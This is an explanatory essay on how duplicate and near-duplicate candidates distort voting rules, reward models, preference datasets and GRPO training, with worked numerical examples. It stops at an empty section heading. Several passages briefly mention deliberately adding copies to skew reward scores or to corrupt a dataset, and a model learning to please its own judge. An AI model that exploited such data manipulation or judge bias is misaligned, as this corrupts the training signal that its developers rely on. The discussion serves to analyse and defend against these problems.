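In *Cloning in Elections* (2010), Edith Elkind, Piotr Faliszewski and Arkadii Slinko studied cloning as a deliberate strategy. In their model, a manipulator decides which candidates to copy and how many times, but can't control how voters order the copies. The same cloning may therefore succeed for some orders and fail for others.

Under the Borda rule, enough copies of B will put B ahead of any rival that at least one voter ranks below B, provided everyone ranks the copies just below B. Each copy adds a full point to B's summed win rate. The rival gains only the fraction of a point equal to the share of voters who prefer it to B. Even if 99% of voters prefer A to B, 99 copies are enough to put B ahead, by 99.01 to 99.

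*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) compares Tideman's criterion with a stricter one, *composition consistency*, which also determines which clone should win. A voting rule must first choose between sets of clones as if each set were one candidate, and then choose within the winning set as if nobody else were running. Suppose 35% of voters rank three candidates B, B′, A, another 25% rank them B′, B, A, and the remaining 40% rank them A, B′, B. Instant runoff eliminates B′ and elects B with 60%. But 65% of voters prefer B′ to B, so composition consistency requires B′ to win. Most of the rules known to be independent of clones fail this test, although one variant of ranked pairs passes.

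A related notion, *obvious independence of clones*, requires that even a candidate with limited ability to analyze the voting rule can see that cloning won't help. Which clone wins matters little if the clones are paraphrases of one answer, but it could matter to two developers with very similar models.

### Near-duplicates are harder than exact copies

Halpern and colleagues note that engineers can often find and merge exact copies of generated text before training. Near-duplicates remain, and they are the usual case because models tend to reword the same few ideas. Procaccia and colleagues give the example of an answer with one adjective replaced by a synonym. Judges have little reason to agree on which version is better, so they split about evenly.

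If annotators split evenly between an option and its copy, the copy adds 0.5 to the original's summed win rate under the Borda rule, and adds to each rival's sum the rate at which that rival beats the original. The copy therefore helps the original against any rival it beats head-to-head and hurts it against any rival that beats it. In the example where 60% prefer A to B, adding B′, an evenly matched copy of B, leaves A ahead by 1.2 to 0.9. But among the 100 annotators from the first section, where A was the Condorcet winner and B led on average win rate, adding seven copies of A would put A first.

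Copies of a candidate can distort the scores even if the ranking stays correct. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes three agents where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B, Elo ratings predict that A beats C only about 63% of the time.

Near-duplicates may also fail to be clones in Tideman's sense, because a judge who finds two paraphrases almost equally good can still rank a third answer between them. Tideman considered fixing voting rules by detecting clones and removing all but one before the count. He rejected the idea partly because the result could change abruptly when a few voters stopped ranking the clones together. Deduplicating a preference dataset creates a similar problem, because someone has to decide how different two answers must be before both can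 stay.

Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, asks how much protection remains when most voters, but not all, rank two candidates next to each other. No rule that follows the majority when two candidates remain can satisfy a strict version of the requirement. Suppose 50 voters rank three candidates A, B, C, another 50 rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them A, C, B. B and C are clones because every voter ranks them next to each other, and A and B are near clones because only one voter separates them. If A wins, B should win when A leaves, but C beats B by 51 to 50. If B or C wins, C should win when B leaves, but A beats C by 51 to 50. The same conflict arises in larger electorates, where the share of voters who separate A from B can be as small as we like.

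A weaker version requires only that one of the two similar candidates can be removed without changing whether the winner comes from the pair. With four or more candidates, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze still fail, however small the share of voters who separate the pair. The failure looks less serious in practice. In Delemazure's counterexample for ranked pairs, the majority between the two similar candidates grows with the electorate, but the majority in every contest involving either of the other two candidates never exceeds 12 votes. When there is a Condorcet winner, ranked pairs and Schulze always satisfy the weaker version, because at least one of the two similar candidates is not the Condorcet winner, and removing it does not change the winner.

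Delemazure also tested the strict version on real votes, including 2,581 elections from an experiment in which a language model wrote statements meant to reflect a group's opinions. In each election, five people ranked four statements. The table shows how often each rule met the requirement.

| Rule | Pairs that all five voters rank together | Pairs that one voter separates | Elections where no loser's removal changes the result |
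|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 100% | 85% | 90% |
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Borda | 91% | 71% | 78% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 74% |

If even one voter dissents, instant runoff and ranked pairs still tend to be unaffected by duplicates, but this is no longer guaranteed. They remain more reliable than Borda and plurality. The sampled elections are a good match for generated text. Clones appeared in 36.5% of them, compared with 17.3% for random rankings, but part of the excess comes from groups whose members all agreed. If five people give the same ranking, each pair of neighbors in it counts as clones, even if the two statements have little in common.

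Perfect clones, which are candidates that every voter ranks next to each other, disappear in larger electorates. Delemazure found none in 1,070 Scottish local elections, even among candidates from the same party. For pairs of candidates that at most 20% of voters separated by ranking someone else between them, instant runoff and ranked pairs met the strict requirement 94% of the time, while Borda and plurality met it 84% of the time.

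### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Losing candidates can change an election's result even when they aren't copies of other candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a requirement broader than protection against copies, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*: whether a group ranks A above B should depend only on how its members rank A against B. But this requirement conflicts with other basic demands. Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with at least three candidates, if a method meets it, always produces a consistent ranking and respects unanimous preferences, then one voter dictates every result.

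The cycle among three annotators in the first section shows the difficulty, because a majority prefers another answer to whichever one wins. Removing the third answer, which also lost, makes majority rule pick that other answer instead. Zavist and Tideman therefore describe independence of clones as a weaker form of consistency that practical rules can achieve. It requires the result to stay the same when a redundant candidate is removed, but not whenever a loser is removed.

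Reward learning can fail the broader requirement. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* simulates its three-color example, described earlier. Given only red and blue, the simulated model almost never chose red, the minority favorite. When the researchers added green, it chose red almost every time.

The same name also describes an assumption about how people choose, which is that the ratio between the chances of choosing A and B stays the same whatever other options are available. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with guesses at someone's favorite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally popular, each gets half the choices. If "feline" is added with the same score as "cat", a model that makes this assumption predicts a third for each. In reality, cat lovers would split their half between "cat" and "feline", and dog lovers would still choose "dog".

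The Bradley-Terry model extends to larger sets by making an answer's chance of being chosen proportional to e^r, where r is its score. This extension has the pet problem, and Xu and colleagues show how it can reverse a learned reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% prefer another. Annotators choose the best of three answers, two of which express the popular idea. Each of those two gets 30% of the choices and the third gets 40%, as in the plurality example. The fit therefore scores the unpopular idea higher, by ln(40/30), or about 0.29. With one answer for each idea, it would score the popular idea higher, by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

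This error is more likely when the starting model often expresses the popular idea. If the model does so 80% of the time and annotators choose from four of its answers, the popular idea makes up about 66% of the answers in sets that contain both ideas but gets only 60% of the choices. The fit therefore assigns the popular idea a lower quality score. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, both standard reward learning and direct preference optimization trained models to express the less popular idea almost every time.

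The researchers also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and used GPT-4 to simulate annotators who wanted a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. These annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they saw one answer from each model or three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. A reward model trained on the pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. One trained on the sets of four did worse than chance and usually favored GPT-3.5. In those sets, the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, so each got about 23%, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

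The experiment used only one prompt, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the subject. The main limitation of the result is that standard reward learning and direct preference optimization fail this way only when each choice has at least three answers, and most preference data consists of pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest converting larger choices into pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws. One is that average win rates still depend on which pairs the dataset contains.

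Some training methods fail even when answers are compared in pairs. *Inclusive learning*, which aims to reflect the range of people's preferences, uses the model's probability of writing an answer as the answer's score. If 60% of people prefer the first of two ideas, the method trains the model to make each wording of it 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. But if the first idea has 10 possible wordings and the second has 100, the ideas' total probabilities are in the ratio 15 to 100, and the model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favor long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words to express has far more possible wordings than one that takes ten.

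### Should copies count?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that independence of clones, the requirement that adding near-copies of an option shouldn't change the result, matters for AI alignment because chatbot answers are often very similar. They compare the problem to a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant, which 52% prefer, and an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters may split their votes, and the Indian restaurant can win under plurality voting even though nobody's preference between the restaurants has changed.

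On the practical side, Procaccia and colleagues point out that if duplicates can change the result, engineers have to check each new batch of answers against the existing data. Accidental repetition can skew the scores, and someone who wants to influence them can add copies on purpose.

The opposing argument is that frequency can be informative: if a model reaches the same answer to an arithmetic problem in most of its independent attempts, that is some evidence that the answer is right. But the Borda rule uses this evidence poorly. In the previous section, adding a copy of C moved B ahead of A and left C last. If C's frequency were a reason to trust C, the copy should have raised C's position.

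Counting copies makes more sense when the opponents are a sample of what a candidate will face. Suppose a company wants to know how often its new model's answers would beat the ones users currently get. If 80% of current answers take the same approach, 80% of the comparisons should be against answers that take it. The average win rate is then an estimate of how often the new model would win, and removing the near-duplicates would make that estimate worse.

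Voting theory treats duplicate voters differently from duplicate candidates. If ten people submit the same ranking, the standard rules count it ten times, because each person is entitled to a vote. But the case for counting duplicate votes depends on where they came from. Conitzer and colleagues note that online votes need protection against one person using several accounts, and that evaluators who influence each other may not deserve to count as fully independent.

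Lanctot and colleagues apply this distinction to AI evaluation by treating each test as a voter and each AI system as a candidate. They want copies of a system to have no effect, but they let copies of a test count because repeating a test gives it more weight. Others have argued that redundant tests shouldn't count either. Nash averaging, a method covered later, has this as one of its aims. Lanctot and colleagues object that an evaluator would then have no way to make one task more important than another.

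On a leaderboard of pairwise comparisons, each model is both a candidate for first place and an opponent against which other models are tested. Counting copies as separate opponents is defensible if the operator has chosen the mix of opponents to represent something, such as the answers people actually receive. It is much harder to defend when the mix depends on how many similar models companies happened to submit.

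## How do near-duplicate answers change a reward model?

Tideman's criterion was written for elections, where only the winner matters. A reward model needs a stronger guarantee, because later training uses the scores of all the answers, and most of the copies in its data are rewordings rather than exact duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues adapted the criterion to reward models, proved that the standard fitting method doesn't satisfy the adapted version, and proposed a method that does.

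### Where near-duplicates come from

Halpern and colleagues observe that a language model's answers to one prompt tend to repeat the same few ideas. The model may swap words, reorder an explanation or write more.

Suppose a model's answers to a question have only three possible meanings. Any four answers must then include at least two that mean the same thing, but exact repeats would still be rare. Even if each successive word had a 90% chance of matching, two 100-word answers would be identical only about 3 times in 100,000.

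The number of versions of an idea in a dataset therefore depends heavily on the model that wrote the answers, its sampling temperature, and how engineers filtered the answers. Prompt writers can add to the imbalance. Procaccia and colleagues mention that Anthropic let its crowdworkers talk to models about any topic, so a dataset may contain many similar questions as well as similar answers.

### Robustness to approximate clones

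Procaccia and colleagues represent each answer as a point in space to define "similar". In practice, the coordinates come from an *embedding model*, a network that converts text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are usually close together. A near-duplicate is an answer whose point is close to that of an existing answer.

Let M be a set of answers, and let r(z) be the score that a method gives to answer z after fitting comparisons among them. Now add a new answer x′ close to some x in M, fit again, and call the new scores r′. The method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every set M and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that any x′ within ε of x satisfies two conditions:

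|r′(x) − r′(x′)| ≤ δ

|r(z) − r′(z)| ≤ δ for every z in M

The first condition requires an answer and its near-duplicate to receive almost the same score. The second requires every existing answer, including x, to keep almost the same score as before. A developer can set any limit on these differences, however small, and a close enough copy must keep them within it. How close the copy must be can depend on M.

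The definition applies only when the recorded win rate for each pair equals the true rate among annotators. This restriction is sensible because when annotators have judged x only a few times, their votes on a near-duplicate are new evidence about x and should change the scores.

### Why the standard fit fails

The standard fit is maximum likelihood with a penalty for large scores. It ranks answers by average win rate, as shown earlier, so adding copies of an opponent can change the order. Procaccia and colleagues use an example with three groups of annotators to prove that this fit isn't robust to such copies.

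| Share of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C |
| 30% | C, A, B |
| 30% | B, C, A |

Each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model, with scores of ln 100 for its favorite, ln 10 for its second choice and 0 for its last. Annotators therefore choose their group's favorite over its second choice 91% of the time and over its last choice 99% of the time. Across all annotators, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64%, and C beats A 55%.

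If we count self-comparisons as ties, A has an average win rate of 53%, B has 50% and C has 47%. Adding an exact copy of C puts B in first place. It lowers A's average to 51%, because A usually loses to C, and raises B's to 53.5%, because B usually beats C.

With a negligible penalty, the fit scores A about 0.12 above B before the change and about 0.10 below B afterward. The gap moved by 0.22, so the score of A or B must have moved by at least 0.11. The copy is at distance zero from C, which is within any ε, so no choice of ε can keep the shift in either score below a tolerance of, say, 0.1. The fit satisfies the first condition here because C and its copy get equal scores, but it fails the second.

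### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens with real text and a neural network. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate the annotators who judged them.

For each comparison in the first dataset, the researchers drew two topics at random from food, art and romance, allowing repeats, and had the model write a short description of Paris focused on each. They then drew one of three annotator types and told the model to choose between the descriptions as that person would. For example, one type really liked food, was mildly interested in romance and was very uninterested in art. The second dataset used the same annotator types but added "restaurants" to the topics as a near-duplicate of food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

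The researchers converted the descriptions to embeddings, trained a small network on each dataset to score them, and averaged the results over 20 training runs. Descriptions focused on romance had the highest average score with the first dataset, and those focused on art had the highest with the second.

The annotator types explain the change. Of the simulated annotators, 40% ranked the topics romance, art, food; 30% ranked them food, romance, art; and 30% ranked them art, food, romance. This is the pattern from the proof, with romance as A, art as B and food as C. If the annotators had followed their instructions perfectly and treated restaurants as food, the average win rates would have been:

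| Topic | Three topics | With restaurants added |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 53.3% | 50% |
| Art | 50% | 55% |
| Food | 46.7% | 47.5% |

The switch occurred as the theory predicts, but it was not guaranteed. Every description was new and appeared in only one comparison, so the network had to generalize from similar texts. A description of restaurants is also a much looser copy than a paraphrase, and the annotators' instructions didn't mention restaurants.

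The experiment is weak evidence about how often this happens in practice. It used one subject and simulated annotators, and the researchers chose preferences that form a cycle. They also told the writing model which topic to focus on. They acknowledge that answers to a plain request to describe Paris might not fall into such distinct categories. They don't estimate how common harmful duplication is in real datasets.

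### Weighting answers by the space around them

The proposed remedy, called the *weighted MLE* (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimation), gives less weight to answers in crowded regions. It has three steps:

1. Choose a space S that represents all possible answers, and place each answer in the dataset at its point in that space.
2. Give each answer y a weight w(y), equal to the fraction of S that is closer to y than to any other answer in the dataset. Any region equally close to several answers is divided evenly among them.
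3. Fit the scores, multiplying each pair's contribution by the weights of both answers.

In symbols, with P(y, z) as the rate at which annotators prefer y to z and σ as the logistic function, the fit minimizes

−Σ w(y) w(z) P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

The first sum runs over pairs of answers, and the second is the penalty for large scores.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a unit square. They place answers at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and then add a near-duplicate of the third answer at (0.9, 1).

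| Answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The two similar answers have a combined weight of 0.420, up from 0.375 for the original alone. If every answer counted equally, their share would have risen from a third to a half. The closer the new answer is to the corner, the less the combined weight changes.

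This corrects the problem in the earlier example with A, B and C, where B overtakes A only if C and its copies make up more than about 42% of the comparison set. With equal weights, adding one copy of C raises their share from 33% to 50%, so B overtakes A. If C and its copy instead split the original third, A stays first.

The weighted fit still ranks answers by average win rate, but against a different mix of opponents. Procaccia and colleagues show that the method approximates a fit to every possible answer in S, using the nearest answer in the dataset in place of each missing one. A score therefore reflects how an answer would do against a random answer from S, rather than against the answers a model usually writes.

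A drawback of this weighting is that an answer with no close neighbors gets a large weight, even if the model almost never produces it. If C in the example were such an answer and half of the space were closest to it, the weighted fit would rank B first even with no extra copies of C in the data.

### What the guarantee requires

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's opinions change gradually across the space. There must be a constant K such that any annotator's scores for two answers a distance d apart differ by at most K × d. Near-duplicates then perform almost equally against every opponent.

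The proof changes the original problem into the new one in three stages. It first adjusts the weights slightly to match those in the new problem. It then splits x into two exact copies that share its weight, which leaves all the scores unchanged. Finally, it adjusts the win rates of one copy to match those of the near-duplicate. If the near-duplicate is at distance ε, the first and last stages each change the scores by at most a constant times √ε. Halving this bound therefore requires a near-duplicate four times as close.

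That constant grows as the penalty λ or the smallest weight in the set shrinks. A crowded dataset contains answers with very small weights, so the guarantee can be much weaker there. The guarantee also provides no single distance that engineers could use as a safe limit while a dataset grows.

The assumption about votes is even harder to meet, because the theorem requires accurate win rates for every pair of answers. One of the Paris datasets has 2,000 descriptions, which form 1,999,000 pairs, but annotators judged only 1,000 of those pairs, once each. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers and treating each group as one candidate, which would give each candidate more comparisons. Preference datasets also only compare answers to the same prompt. The researchers expect similar results in that case, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

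Despite this gap, the weighted fit worked in the Paris experiment. Average scores for the three topics stayed roughly the same when restaurants were added, and romance remained first.

Procaccia and colleagues used a unit cube in 1,500 dimensions as the space of possible answers and estimated the weights by finding the nearest description to each of 100,000 random points. The cube is an awkward choice because most of it doesn't correspond to any plausible description of Paris. OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, so no two descriptions can be more than 2 units apart, while a random point in the cube is typically more than 10 units from all of them. The researchers raise a similar concern and tried a second space, limited to points whose coordinates were each within a factor of two of one found in the data. Romance again came first with both datasets. This agreement is encouraging, but both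 tests used the same two sets of descriptions.

The guarantee also depends on the embedding. Two recipes that differ only in whether they include peanuts would probably be close in most embeddings, but someone with a peanut allergy would judge them very differently. The theorem allows for this if K is large enough, but then even very similar texts may be too far apart for the guarantee to be useful. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method replaces finding duplicates with specifying when two answers count as close.

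### How should near-duplicates share their weight?

In the square example, the near-duplicate gets 94% of the pair's combined weight and the original gets 6%. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) criticize this uneven split in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. They also point out that the weights jump when a near-duplicate becomes an exact duplicate. As the new answer moves along the edge toward (1, 1), the original's weight falls toward zero, but when the two points coincide, the tie rule gives each of them half of 0.375.

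The uneven split does little harm to a reward model when there are plenty of votes. Near-duplicates have almost the same win rates, so the other answers' scores depend mainly on the pair's combined weight. The split matters more when votes are few, because a handful of noisy votes on the copy can outweigh a long record of votes on the original. Berriaud and Wattenhofer warn that someone could exploit this to corrupt a dataset by adding copies that take weight away from genuine entries.

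Their alternative draws a ball of fixed radius around each item. Each point inside a ball has one vote, split equally among the items whose balls contain it. An item's weight is its share of all the votes. The next table compares the two methods for three answers on a line, at positions 0, 10 and 10.1.

| Method | Answer at 0 | Answer at 10 | Answer at 10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest region, with S from 0 to 11 | 45.5% | 45.9% | 8.6% |
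| Nearest region, with S from −10 to 20 | 50.0% | 16.8% | 33.2% |
| Overlapping balls of radius 1 | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |

The first two rows use the same answers, but extending the space reverses which of the near-duplicates gets more weight. The balls give the near-duplicates equal weights without anyone having to choose the boundaries of the space, but someone still has to choose the radius, which determines how far apart two answers can be and still share weight.

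Berriaud and Wattenhofer also prove that no method can have every desirable property. Two such properties are that mirror-image answers get equal weights, and that splitting an answer into ever closer copies leaves the group's total weight unchanged. If a method has both and is applied to one answer and a distant group of three, the group's total weight must approach one half as the group shrinks toward a single point.

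If two of the group's three answers are much closer to each other than to the third, the same rules give the third a weight of 1/4 and the other two 1/8 each. If all three are equally far apart, each gets 1/6. In both cases the three answers can be arbitrarily close together, so nearly identical answers can get very different weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore relax the second rule. They require near-duplicates to get similar weights and a new copy to have little effect on the weights of distant answers, but they allow the total weight of a group to change.

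They developed this method mainly for weighting the tasks in a benchmark, and they support it with proofs rather than experiments on reward models. It could be difficult to use on text embeddings. Two balls whose centers are a tenth of a radius apart share about 94% of their area in two dimensions, but only about 5% of their volume in 1,500 dimensions. Near-duplicates would therefore keep almost all their separate weights unless the radius were very large compared with the distance between them.

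### What deduplication can achieve

A simpler remedy is to remove the duplicates before training. Procaccia and colleagues note that for exact copies, combining their votes and treating them as one answer is enough. In the example with A, B and C, this restores the original three answers and puts A back in first place.

That works because their fit gives every pair of distinct answers equal weight, regardless of how many votes it has. Reward-model training usually adds one term to the loss for each recorded comparison instead. The network already gives identical texts identical scores, so relabeling them as one answer would change nothing. To reduce the influence of the copies, engineers would have to delete some of the comparisons or give them less weight.

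Merging near-duplicates requires the cutoff discussed earlier and can also distort win rates. Suppose an engineer merges two similar answers that beat a rival 60% and 50% of the time. With equal numbers of votes on each, the merged answer wins 55% of the time. Adding a copy of the first answer raises this to 56.7%, and making the copy closer to the original doesn't remove the change. Procaccia and colleagues therefore argue that preprocessing can't make the standard fit robust to approximate clones, because the definition of robustness must hold for every tolerance, however small.

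Keeping one answer from each group of near-duplicates avoids averaging, but the result can depend on the order in which answers are processed. Suppose X is similar to Y and Y is similar to Z, but X and Z are too different to count as duplicates. A program that starts with Y keeps only Y, while one that starts with X keeps both X and Z.

Another option is to sort answers into groups, give each group the same total weight, and divide that weight among its members. Berriaud and Wattenhofer point out that hard group boundaries lack the smoothness they want, because a small change in an answer can move it into a different group. The choice of groups can also decide the winner. In the Paris example, grouping restaurants with food gives romance the highest average win rate, 53% to art's 50%. Making restaurants a separate group gives art the lead, 55% to 50%.

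## How does sampling temperature change which answer wins?

How many near-duplicates a dataset contains depends partly on a setting that engineers choose before anyone compares anything. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every possible next token i it computes a number ℓᵢ, and the sampling temperature T determines how those numbers become probabilities:

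P(token i) = e^(ℓᵢ/T) / Σ e^(ℓⱼ/T)

At temperature T = 1, the model samples each token with the probability it assigned to that token. Any other temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model gives two tokens 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds from 9:1 to 81:1, so the more likely token gets 98.8%. A temperature of 2 reduces the odds to 3:1. In the limit as T approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called *greedy decoding*.

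An experiment can involve three temperatures. The temperature used to generate the candidate answers determines which answers are compared. If a language model judges those answers, its temperature affects how firmly and consistently it picks a winner. When someone tests a finished model, the test temperature changes the answers it gives. "Temperature 0.7" in a paper could refer to any of these.

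### Writing the candidates at a lower temperature

In the earlier example's population of judges, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. B has the highest average win rate once C makes up more than 40% of the comparison set. Suppose a model writes A and B 31% of the time each and C 38% of the time. If temperature acted on whole answers, halving it would square those shares and rescale them to total 100%. The table shows the result for several temperatures.

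| Temperature | Share of A and of B | Share of C | Highest average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.2% each | 35.6% | A, by 1.1 percentage points |
| 1 | 31.0% each | 38.0% | A, by 0.5 |
| 0.71 | 30.0% each | 40.0% | Tie |
| 0.5 | 28.6% each | 42.9% | B, by 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 23.5% each | 53.0% | B, by 3.3 |

These margins are small, but training can enlarge them. With the same judges and β = 10, a model trained on comparisons from the second row would produce A about 55% of the time, while the same model trained on comparisons from the fourth row would produce B about 57% of the time.

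Lowering the temperature helps B here because C is the most common answer. If C started at 30% and A and B at 35% each, a temperature of 0.5 would shrink C's share to 27% and extend A's lead.

### Real temperature works token by token

The table is only an illustration, because it applies temperature to whole answers. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that temperature sampling rescales the probabilities at every token, while sharpening whole answers would rescale them once, at the end. The two procedures can favor different answers. According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), sharpening whole answers favors tokens that lead to a few likely continuations, while a low temperature favors tokens that lead to many unlikely ones.

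This can reverse the effect in the example. Suppose A and B begin with the same token, which the model picks 62% of the time before splitting evenly between them, and C begins with a different token. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of the shared token against C's first token become 62² to 38². C's share therefore falls from 38% to 27%, and A's lead grows from 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points. Applying the same temperature to whole answers would have put B ahead.

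The number of ways an answer is worded also matters. If C's 38% were split equally between two wordings, squaring the probability of each text separately would also reduce C to 27%. The shares of A, B and C at one temperature therefore aren't enough to predict their shares at another, so an engineer would have to sample at both temperatures and count the answers.

A high temperature also doesn't guarantee a wide range of ideas. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) describes the extra variety as mostly differences in phrasing, so a higher temperature can replace exact copies with near-duplicates. In the paper's proposed method, the model writes a brief plan at one temperature and then the answer at a lower one. On 182 programming problems, with temperatures tuned for each method, a model solved 55 problems within ten attempts when it used plans and 48 when it didn't. With a single attempt,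 it solved 30 with plans and 34 without, so the individual answers were slightly worse.

### What happened in preference training

Experiments on preference training have varied the sampling temperature directly. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write the first four tokens of each answer and Google's smaller Gemma-2-9B-it write the rest. They sampled five answers per prompt, scored them with an existing reward model, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring as a preference pair. They trained Gemma on these pairs with direct preference optimization and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed opponent.

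| Writing temperature | Reward gap between best and worst answer | Consistency with the model being trained | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0148 | 0.91 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.0153 | 0.90 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.0157 | 0.88 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.0162 | 0.86 | 70.6% |

The consistency figure compares the probability the model assigns to an answer's tokens with what is typical for its own writing, so values near 1 are typical. As the temperature rose, the average reward of the answers barely changed, but the gap between the best and worst widened. Wang and colleagues argue that a low temperature leaves too little difference between answers for the model to learn from, while a high one trains it on text it would rarely write.

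The steady changes in the two middle columns support the mechanism better than the win rates do. If each prompt counted as an independent win or loss, a win rate of about 71% on 805 prompts would have a standard error of 1.6 points. That is nearly as large as the whole spread in the last column, so the peak at 0.7 could be chance.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, found that below a certain temperature, repeated answers to one prompt were largely identical, so those answers couldn't form preference pairs. This temperature differed between models.

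A calculation suggests why such a limit might appear suddenly. Suppose an answer requires 100 word choices, and at each one the model gives its preferred word a 90% probability and an alternative 10%, regardless of what it chose before. At a temperature of 1, two answers are identical about twice in a billion tries. At 0.5 they match 9% of the time, and at 0.25 they match 97% of the time. If the model is surer of each word, its answers nearly always match at a higher temperature than this.

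Jin and colleagues found that, on AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7b-it improved as the sampling temperature fell toward 1, and Gemma2-2b-it improved as it fell toward 0.9. Going much lower made both models worse. The researchers suggest that lower temperatures helped by producing *hard negatives*, rejected answers that the model could easily mistake for good ones.

One experiment used school mathematics problems, and the preferred answer was always correct. The rejected answer was one of four types: a reply to an unrelated prompt, a reply to a different mathematics problem, a wrong solution sampled at temperature 1, or a wrong solution sampled at temperature 0.7. The trained model was better with each successive type, in that order.

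The best temperature can vary even for one model. When Jin and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt and used different training objectives, they searched temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2 and selected 0.8 for Mistral-7b-it. In the other experiment, lowering the temperature had helped only within a range above 0.8. A larger sample is more likely to include two distinct answers, which may be why a lower temperature can work.

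These experiments measured the quality of the trained model, and changing the temperature changes several things at once that affect quality. None of the experiments tested whether temperature reverses the order of two particular answers, as in the A, B, C example. The next section covers how engineers choose pairs by reward.

### Rewarding an answer for beating its own group

Some recent training methods build a new comparison set at every step. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the answers with rewards above the group's average more likely. The reward can itself be comparative, such as the fraction of the group that an answer beats.

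That reward is, in expectation, the answer's average win rate against the model's current output, at whatever temperature the model samples. The comparison set therefore changes as the model learns. Suppose training starts with C at 50% and A and B at 25% each. B has the highest average win rate at 57.5%, followed by A at 55% and C at 44%, so training makes C rarer. Once C's share drops below 40%, A has the highest rate. Once A is more than twice as common as C, B's rate falls below 50% and training starts to make B rarer too. A eventually takes over in this idealized version because it beats both other answers, which keeps its win rate from falling below 50%. A reward model fitted once to the original answers would have kept favoring B.

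This works out well only because A is a Condorcet winner. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then whenever one answer becomes common, the answer that beats it becomes more successful, so no answer can keep its lead.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of rewarding a model for writing long research reports. For each prompt, the model wrote eight reports and a larger model judged them. One method compared all 28 pairs and rewarded each report with its win rate. Another ran repeated knockout tournaments, each taking seven comparisons when reports met in pairs, and added up each report's wins. On a separate benchmark, the model scored 32.1 before training. After two passes through the training data, it scored 50.6 with win rates over all pairs, 50.7 with the best method that graded reports individually, and 55.1 with the best tournament.

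Scores depended heavily on the tournament's design. Ten versions, differing in the size of the comparison groups and the number of repeats, scored between 41.2 and 52.3 after the first pass, and the version that came last then came first after the second. Because results varied this much, the score of the best version probably overstates the advantage of tournaments. The same model also served as judge in training and on the benchmark, which could inflate the scores of any method that learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly.

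Yang and colleagues warn that the training reward can't show whether the model is improving, since the opponents keep changing. With win rates over all pairs, the group's average is always 50%, however good or bad the reports are, because every comparison has one winner and one loser.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, found a related problem with rewards designed to prevent near-duplicates. A developer may add a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, but one answer's distinctiveness also raises the bonuses of the others, and so raises the average. Gao and colleagues prove that, for a group of K answers, the expected update equals

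effect on the answer's own reward − (1/(K − 1)) × effect on the rest of the group's rewards

If the aim is a higher total reward for the group, the second term should have a weight of +1. In a group of K answers, a bonus based on differences between pairs of answers therefore keeps only (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its intended weight, which is 3/7 for groups of eight, a third for groups of four, and zero for groups of two. With two answers, the bonus is the same for both and cancels, so two different good answers get no training signal, just like two copies of one good answer.

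Team-GRPO, an alternative to GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward. Both methods were tested on survey questions where the model should reproduce the spread of human opinion, using two answers per question. The squared error was 0.20 before training. GRPO raised it to 0.49 by concentrating on the majority answer, and Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08.

### The judge's temperature

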